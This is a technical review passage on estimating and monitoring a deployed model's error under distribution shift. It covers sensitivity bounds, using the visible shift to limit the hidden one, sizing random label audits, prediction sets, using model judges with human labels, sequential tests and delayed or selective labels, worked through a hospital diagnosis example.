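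Choi and colleagues then widen the interval to allow for sampling error by repeatedly resampling the patients. The result supports the candidate if the whole widened interval is below zero and the reference if it is all above zero. Otherwise, they defer the decision.

They tested this in 15 simulated conditions with 1,000 runs each, and the reference model was truly better in all of them. The source sample had between 100 and 500 patients, and follow-up ended early (censoring) for 30%, 50% or 70% of them. Before the allowance for sampling error, subtraction gave intervals about 2.5 times as wide as the direct method's. With γ = 0.2, the direct method correctly supported the reference model in 25% to 84% of runs across conditions, compared with 7% to 20% for subtraction. The direct method supported the wrong model in at most one run in 1,000 in any condition.

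The widened intervals were still too narrow. They should contain the full range of possible differences in 95% of runs, but for the direct method they did so in 88% to 94% of runs with 30% or 50% censoring, and in only 81% to 86% with 70% censoring. More patients did not solve the problem, since coverage was still 86% with 500 source patients and heavy censoring. Choi and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The low rate of wrong decisions is also less reassuring because the simulation matched the form of the fitted models and never included a concept shift larger than γ.

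Three applications used data from real patients. The first moved breast cancer models from Rotterdam to a German study, the second from earlier to later Rotterdam patients, and the third from one trial of Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, to the next. Choi and colleagues used the target outcomes only to check the results. The table covers 100 random splits of the source data for each application, with γ = 0.2.

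| Application | Width by subtraction ÷ direct width (median) | Splits supporting the candidate, direct | Splits supporting the candidate, subtraction | Splits where later outcomes clearly favoured the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam to Germany | 1.8 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier to later Rotterdam | 2.0 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Wilms tumour trials | 13.0 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The direct method reached a decision more often, but it still deferred in at least 70 of the 100 splits. Narrower intervals did not always produce more decisions, as the intervals narrowed most in the Wilms tumour comparison, which had the fewest decisions. Among the later Rotterdam patients, the outcomes clearly favoured the candidate in every split, yet the method supported it in only 11. The splits reuse the same patients, so they are not 100 separate tests.

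Whenever the bounds supported one model over the other, estimates from the later outcomes favoured the same model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because all those estimates favoured the candidate, so a rule that always picked the candidate would also have agreed with them every time. In one of the main Wilms tumour analyses, the difference estimated from later outcomes fell outside the direct range (before the sampling allowance) for every γ up to 0.5. The true shift may have been larger than γ = 0.5 allows, the model of the source data may have been wrong, or chance may have affected the later estimate.

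### Choosing γ without target labels

All these ranges depend on γ, which the hospital cannot estimate from the new scans. The scans are equally compatible with a γ of 0.1 and a γ of 2, for the same reason that the hospital could not detect the narrower disease definition from them. A critic could fairly say that sensitivity analysis replaces one untestable assumption with another, and that a team that wants reassurance can choose a small γ.

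That criticism is strongest when a team reports the range for only one γ. The team can instead report the γ at which its decision would change. If the hospital's limit for the error is 20%, the highest possible error reaches that limit at γ = 0.24. The hospital can then say that the model is within its limit unless the odds of disease among comparable patients have changed by more than 27%. Doctors may still not know whether the odds have changed that much, but they can discuss it because it is a question about patients.

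Choi and colleagues recommend using clinical knowledge or outside evidence to justify a range of values. If experts think that the odds could differ by a factor of up to 1.25 in either direction, γ is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Choi and colleagues give this as an illustration, not as a suggested default.

Past months with complete diagnoses also provide evidence, but it is noisy. Suppose two months each have 550 patients with the sign, and the true chance of disease is the same in both. The difference between the measured log-odds then has a standard error of about 0.16, so the hospital would need far more than two months of diagnoses to establish that real changes usually stay below 0.1. If it took the largest difference in its records as γ, part of that value would be due to chance.

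γ also has to cover changes in the mix of patients within each recorded group. In the earlier example, more of the patients with the sign were young, and the share who were ill fell from 82% to 74%, a change of 0.45 in log-odds. A hospital that recorded only the sign would need a γ of at least 0.45 to allow for this. Choi and colleagues face the same problem because they group patients by the two models' predictions, and patients with the same predictions can differ in other ways.

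### Using the visible shift to limit the hidden one

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, propose getting the limit from the data. They suggest that the shift in the inputs, which is measurable, usually sets an upper limit on the shift in outcomes given those inputs.

Jin and colleagues' evidence comes from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. Together, the projects cover 680 studies at 65 sites and test 25 hypotheses. The recorded covariates include age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Since every site had recorded its outcomes, Jin and colleagues could treat one site's outcomes as missing, predict its result from another site, and check the prediction. They built intervals meant to contain the target site's result 95% of the time, under four assumptions.

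Intervals that assumed no difference between sites contained the result too rarely. Intervals that assumed covariate shift also contained it too rarely, and sometimes did worse than those that assumed no difference, because they understated the uncertainty left after reweighting. Worst-case intervals, which allow any change up to a fixed size, reached the target coverage but were very wide. Jin and colleagues had set that size from the shifts observed across the sites, which a real user could not do. Intervals that assumed the hidden shift was no larger than the visible one reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much shorter than the worst-case intervals.

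The comparison depends on how one measures the two shifts. For the visible shift, t, Jin and colleagues take how far the average of each covariate has moved, in standard deviations, and combine these figures as a root mean square. They measure the hidden shift in standard deviations too, using s, the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the covariates don't explain. The interval is then

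reweighted estimate ± t × s

They report that the pattern became clear only after this standardisation.

Jin and colleagues did not design the formula for this purpose, but applying it to the hospital shows roughly how wide a range it gives. The share of patients with the sign has moved by 0.21, or 0.42 standard deviations. With the model's mistakes as the outcome, s is 0.355. The range is therefore 16.5% ± 15.0 points, or 1.5% to 31.5%, which is slightly wider than the range for γ = 1. In the month with the narrower definition, the inputs have not moved, so t is zero and the range shrinks to the single value 15%, although the true error is 35%.

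Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of random shift. In this model, a population consists of a very large number of equally common types of people, defined by both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. Moving to another site makes each type a little more or less common, at random and independently of the rest. Because the same random process affects recorded and unrecorded characteristics, they shift by similar amounts, so the shift in the recorded ones indicates how far the unrecorded ones have probably moved.

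The theory guarantees less coverage than the intervals achieved. It implies that the standardised hidden shift tends to be no larger than the visible one. But both shifts are random, and in the model's least favourable case, with many covariates, the hidden shift stays within the limit only about 68% of the time. The higher coverage across the 25 hypotheses is therefore an empirical finding about these experiments.

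Jin and colleagues restrict their interpretation to settings like these, where sites try to do the same thing and differ by accident. Their counterexamples include one site deliberately recruiting students while another recruits middle-aged people, and a study that changes the experimental materials. If researchers force the recorded covariates to match across sites, the visible shift is zero and gives no information about the hidden shift. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in a dataset of 13 participant groups that researchers had chosen to be different, but there the limit was much larger than necessary. They attribute this to the researchers having mainly varied characteristics they could observe.

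The predicted results are also averages, mostly of a treatment's effect in an experiment, rather than the error rates of a deployed model. A model's mistakes may be concentrated in a small group of patients, where a change barely affects the average over all patients. Many of the changes that worry a hospital, such as a new scanner or guideline, are deliberate and affect many patients in the same direction.

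Other researchers have nevertheless begun to cite the finding in quite different settings. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026), for example, studies language models that answer surveys in place of consumers. It describes the result as an empirical bound and uses it to argue for checking both kinds of shift before relying on reweighting. That advice is sensible, but the random-shift model gives no reason to expect the bound to hold for these simulated surveys, because language models differ from human respondents in more than small accidental ways.

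Jin and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the ratio between hidden and visible shifts from earlier experiments at the same sites. Its coverage was close to 95%. A hospital with diagnoses for enough past months could similarly calculate the ratio for each month and use those ratios to set the next month's limit.

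## What a small sample of new labels adds

A hospital can estimate the model's current error without assuming anything about what has changed by asking specialists to diagnose a random sample of this month's patients, called an audit sample. Because the sample is drawn at random from the target data, the model's error rate on it equals the target error on average, whether the change is covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or any mixture of them. In the month when the scans looked normal, specialists diagnosing 100 patients would find about 15 mistakes by the model if nothing had changed and about 35 under the narrower definition of the disease.

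An audit needs correct diagnoses for a random sample of patients, and the sample must be large enough that the result isn't mostly due to chance. It doesn't require overlap, importance weights or a calibrated model, and it works the same way for a full image as for a single sign.

### The size of the sample

Suppose the hospital wants to tell an error of 20% from one of 15%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the error is still 15%, and it wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the error has reached 20%. Those two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, and the normal approximation gives

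labels needed = [1.645 × √(0.15 × 0.85) + 0.842 × √(0.20 × 0.80)]² / (0.20 − 0.15)²

which is about 340. With 342 diagnoses, the hospital would raise the alarm if the model was wrong about 63 patients or more.

| Current error to detect, against 15% | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 35% | 25 |
| 25% | 90 |
| 20% | 340 |
| 17% | 2,040 |
| 16% | 8,030 |

Detecting a rise in error half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. A small audit is therefore better at catching severe failures than slow declines in performance.

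These figures treat 15% as a fixed limit. If the hospital instead wants to know whether the error has risen since it measured 15% on 1,000 old patients, the audit needs about 500 labels instead of 340, because the earlier measurement is also uncertain. If the hospital cares only about the 1,000 patients it saw this month, about 255 labels are enough, because it has then checked a quarter of them directly.

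A random sample must be larger to detect a change in a rare group. Suppose 5% of patients are children, and the hospital wants to detect the same rise from 15% to 20% among them. It would have to sample about 6,800 patients to get 342 children. Since the hospital knows each patient's age, it can sample only children and needs just those 342 diagnoses. It can't sample only ill patients, because it doesn't know who is ill until they are diagnosed. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of ill patients the model misses, the hospital needs about 250 ill patients. That takes about 500 diagnoses if half of all patients are ill, but about 12,600 if only 2% are.

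### A guarantee for every class

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, by Han, Qu and colleagues, works out how many labels are needed for a more demanding goal, prediction sets with class-conditional coverage. A prediction set is a list of plausible labels a model returns when it is unsure. The model scores how badly each label fits the input, and the set includes every label that scores at or below a threshold. Coverage is how often the set contains the true label. Class-conditional coverage requires, say, 90% for each class separately, so that good results on common classes can't hide failures on rare ones. The right threshold for a class is then the 90th percentile of that label's scores on the target inputs that truly belong to the class.

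Han and colleagues prove that old labels and unlimited new inputs are not, in general, enough to determine these thresholds, for the same reason that the hospital could not detect the narrower definition from its scans. A rule chosen without new labels has to cover every class under every labelling that fits the images, so its sets are larger than necessary under some of those labellings.

With new labels, the total needed grows as

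K × log K / ε²

where K is the number of classes and ε is the largest error allowed in any threshold. The factor K is there because each class has its own threshold, and log K because all K estimates have to be good at once. Going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies the cost by about 20. No plan that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case, though the proof doesn't cover plans that adapt as labels come in. The rate applies to useful sets, since a model that always lists every label covers every class without a single new label.

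A team also can't request labels for 50 members of a rare class before it knows which cases belong to that class. In one simulation with 345 classes, each class needed at least 91 labels to get a usable threshold. The researchers drew 345 × 91 cases at random, which would be enough if every class were equally common. But class frequencies in the population varied by a factor of ten, and on average 59% of the classes got fewer than 91 labels.

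The experiments on real shifts aimed for 90% coverage. The table compares one old threshold shared by all classes with a separate old threshold for each class.

| Shift | Overall, shared | Worst class, shared | Worst class, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by new people (60 classes) | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Corrupted small photographs (100 classes) | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| Sketches to photographs (345 classes) | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% |
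| Actions from another dataset (5 classes) | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In the shift from sketches to photographs, the prediction sets contained the true label 97% of the time overall, but less than half the time for one class. Separate thresholds improved coverage for that class, but the average set grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9, and coverage fell for the weakest tenth of classes.

A small sample of new labels did not improve on a large set of old ones. For actions by new people, thresholds based on 19 new labels per class covered the weakest tenth of classes 76% of the time, compared with 79% for separate thresholds based on old labels. It took about 42 new labels per class, or 2,500 in total, to match the old thresholds. With a guarantee for all 60 classes at once, the thresholds were not all usable until there were at least 74 labels per class.

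### Labelling only after an alarm

MD3 and STUDD save labels by requesting them only after a label-free alarm. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) proposes two more methods that do this. One tracks the model's average uncertainty, and the other runs a KS test on each feature.

When the uncertainty alarm goes off, the software requests labels for equal numbers of cases from before and after the alarm. It trains a classifier on each half, tests it on the other half, and compares the errors with those from randomly shuffled halves. Unusually high errors confirm that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Otherwise the software discards the alarm and leaves the model unchanged.

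On seven synthetic datasets, the uncertainty version requested between 13% and 35% of the labels and often detected changes about as well as established detectors that had every label. On an eighth, the relation between inputs and labels changed but the distribution of inputs did not. Both versions requested no labels and detected no change, while three detectors with full labels scored between 0.86 and 0.98 out of 1.

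The KS version also raised no alarm on a real dataset, USENET1, where the model's accuracy stayed at 57%, the same as with no updates. The uncertainty version reached 85% using 31% of the labels.

### A few labels at regular intervals

CDSeer, the detector behind the regular labelling in *Time to Retrain?*, works as follows:

1. Group the latest 1,000 or so inputs into at most about ten clusters of similar cases.
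2. Ask an expert to label one case from each cluster, and keep the 15 most recent labels.
3. Spread those labels to nearby unlabelled cases, and train a second model, the inspector, on the result.
4. Raise an alarm if the inspector and the deployed model start to disagree more often.

Three of the datasets used to test CDSeer contain concept shift with no change in the inputs. On one of them, network records from Ericsson, CDSeer found both shifts with labels for 0.6% of the cases, and 71% of its alarms were correct. ECHO, an established detector, also found both, but it needed labels for 48% of the cases and only 14% of its alarms were correct. On the other two datasets, which are synthetic, CDSeer found 80% of the shifts on average, and 48% of its alarms were correct on one and 62% on the other.

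CDSeer does impressively well with so few labels, but it relies on similar cases having the same label. At the hospital, all 550 patients with the sign would fall into one cluster, and CDSeer would apply one patient's diagnosis to all of them, although 250 are ill and 300 healthy under the narrower definition. CDSeer also lets experts swap a case for an easier one from the same cluster. This saves time, but it hides mistakes if the easy cases are the ones the model gets right. The labels can trigger an alarm, but they are not a random sample and don't measure the error rate.

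### Correcting a model judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a second model, the judge, to mark every case, then uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the judge's average:

estimated error = share of all cases that the judge marks as mistakes + average over the labelled cases of (1 if a real mistake, otherwise 0) − (1 if the judge marks a mistake, otherwise 0)

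Here the judge is the second model from the earlier hospital example. Under the new definition, the deployed model is wrong for about 35% of patients, but the judge shares most of those mistakes and disagrees with it for only 10%. If a check of 100 random diagnoses finds 34 mistakes, and the judge marked 11 of the 100 as mistakes, the correction is 23 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 10% gives an estimate of 33%.

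The correction works however bad the judge is, but a bad judge saves no labels. In this example, the estimate has about a quarter more variance than one based on the 100 diagnoses alone. Later versions of the method fix this by giving a poor judge less weight. With the best possible weight, this judge would save the hospital about 1% of its labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much any judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the real mistakes, no unbiased method that uses a random sample and treats the judge as a black box can stretch the labels by more than a factor of

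1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge's marks are no more accurate than the model's own answers, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. An audit that needs 340 labels without the judge would still need at least 170, even with unlimited judged cases.

For example, suppose the model makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and the judge also marks 150 cases wrongly. Even if the judge flags every real mistake, it also flags 150 cases the model got right, so half of its flags are wrong. The factor in this case is 1.7. A judge that errs half as often as the model could raise the limit to four.

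Dorner and colleagues measured how much a model judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no marks, the reduction stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee any reduction, because a judge can agree on nearly every easy case and still be useless at finding mistakes.

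The limit matters less when judging is easier than predicting. For example, a judge that reads a patient's later test results has information the deployed model lacked, so it could be much more accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses bounds on the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. Those bounds have to hold for the new data, which is doubtful if the meaning of the labels has changed.

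Checking only the cases where judge and model disagree is a sensible way to find individual errors. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a radiology system in which administrators inspect these discrepancies. Under the narrower definition, though, this check would find only 50 of the hospital model's 350 mistakes, because the judge makes the other 300 too.

### Choosing which cases to label

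Active testing samples the cases most likely to be informative more often, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a model is wrong about 1% of one half of patients and 29% of the other half. Sampling mostly from the difficult half cuts the number of labels needed to measure the overall 15% error rate by about 40% compared with a plain random sample. If a shift reversed the two rates, the weighted estimate would still be right on average, but the same sampling plan would need more than twice as many labels as a plain random sample.

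*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a judge. The method favours cases where the real loss probably differs most from what the judge's answers suggest, but gives every case some chance of selection. On tabular and image tasks, it estimated the error more accurately than existing methods and needed fewer labels to reach reliable confidence intervals.

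Every case needs that small chance of being selected. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests directing labels to the cases where a model is most uncertain, because it often underperforms there. If the hospital labels only those cases, it will never examine the mistakes the model makes confidently, and a new guideline can create hundreds of them.

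### Checking again and again

A hospital that runs a fresh test at the 5% level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changes. Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains one way to do this, called testing by betting. The test starts with a wealth of 1, bets at each new label against the claim that the error is acceptable, and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 (for a 5% false-alarm rate). To test for an error above 15%, the hospital could multiply the wealth by 1.33 for each mistake and by 0.94 for each correct prediction. The wealth doesn't grow on average unless the error exceeds 15%. An alarm takes about 330 labels on average if the true error is 20%, and about 50 if it is 35%. Staff can look at the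 result after every diagnosis. The paper is about updates to language models, and uses a judge to correct the estimate and to choose which prompts to label.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction for the judge's errors to monitoring. In each period, the monitor combines a few true labels with many from a judge. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the error before deployment plus a tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds whatever the shift or the judge's quality, but only if the labelled cases are representative of each period.

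Averaging error since deployment makes the monitor slow to detect a rise after a long period of low error. If the hospital's error is 15% for a year and then jumps to 35%, the running average is only 16.5% after the first bad month. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average doesn't cross the limit until the fifth bad month, even if every month's error is known exactly.

### Labels that arrive on their own

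Many organisations would rather use the outcomes they already receive. These are free, but they can be late, selective or altered by the model's decisions.

Late labels delay the detection of falling performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used a simulated mental-health task to test a detector that raises an alarm when precision drops by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after performance began to fall. With realistic delays of months to years, it never went off during the simulation. A random audit helps only if someone can determine the labels sooner, for instance by reading a scan again, and not if they depend on an outcome that takes five years to happen.

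Delay also distorts the estimate if some outcomes take longer to confirm than others. Suppose the hospital can rule out the disease in a week but needs two months to confirm it. The first labels then come almost entirely from healthy patients, for whom the old model was wrong 20% of the time, so its error looks like 20% instead of 15%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) reports a simulated run of this type in which recall appeared to be 0.859 when it was 0.711. The paper attributes the gap to the class whose labels arrive first, but recall depends only on the positive cases, so an excess of negatives can't explain it. Over 200 runs of a similar simulation, the average bias in recall was close to zero.

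Selective labels cause much larger errors. Suppose a lender's model flags 80 of 100 bad loans. The lender approves the other 20, which all fail, and lends to only 10% of the flagged applicants as a test. It then observes 8 flagged bad loans and 20 missed ones, so recall appears to be 29% (8 of 28) instead of 80%. In simulations with the same 10% rule, Prati and de Faria found that recall computed from the available labels was too low by 0.43 on average.

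The lender can correct this by counting each randomly tested applicant ten times, much as a hospital can reweight selectively labelled old records. On a real set of 284,807 card transactions with simulated gaps in the labels, this weighting brought the average bias in recall to within 0.005. Prati and de Faria propose an alternative, which fills each gap with the model's calibrated probability. It was off by 0.01 when labels arrived immediately, but by 0.14 when they were late. The weighting gives noisier estimates when few cases have labels, and it works only if the lender knows each applicant's chance of being tested.

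Weighting can't correct a label that the model's warning has changed. Suppose the model warns about 100 patients, 80 of whom would have fallen ill, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The records then show 60 false alarms instead of 20. A random audit of the same records would find the same 60%, because the records can't show what would have happened without treatment. The hospital would need a diagnosis made before treatment begins, or a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors don't see the warning, though withholding it may be unethical if the treatment works.
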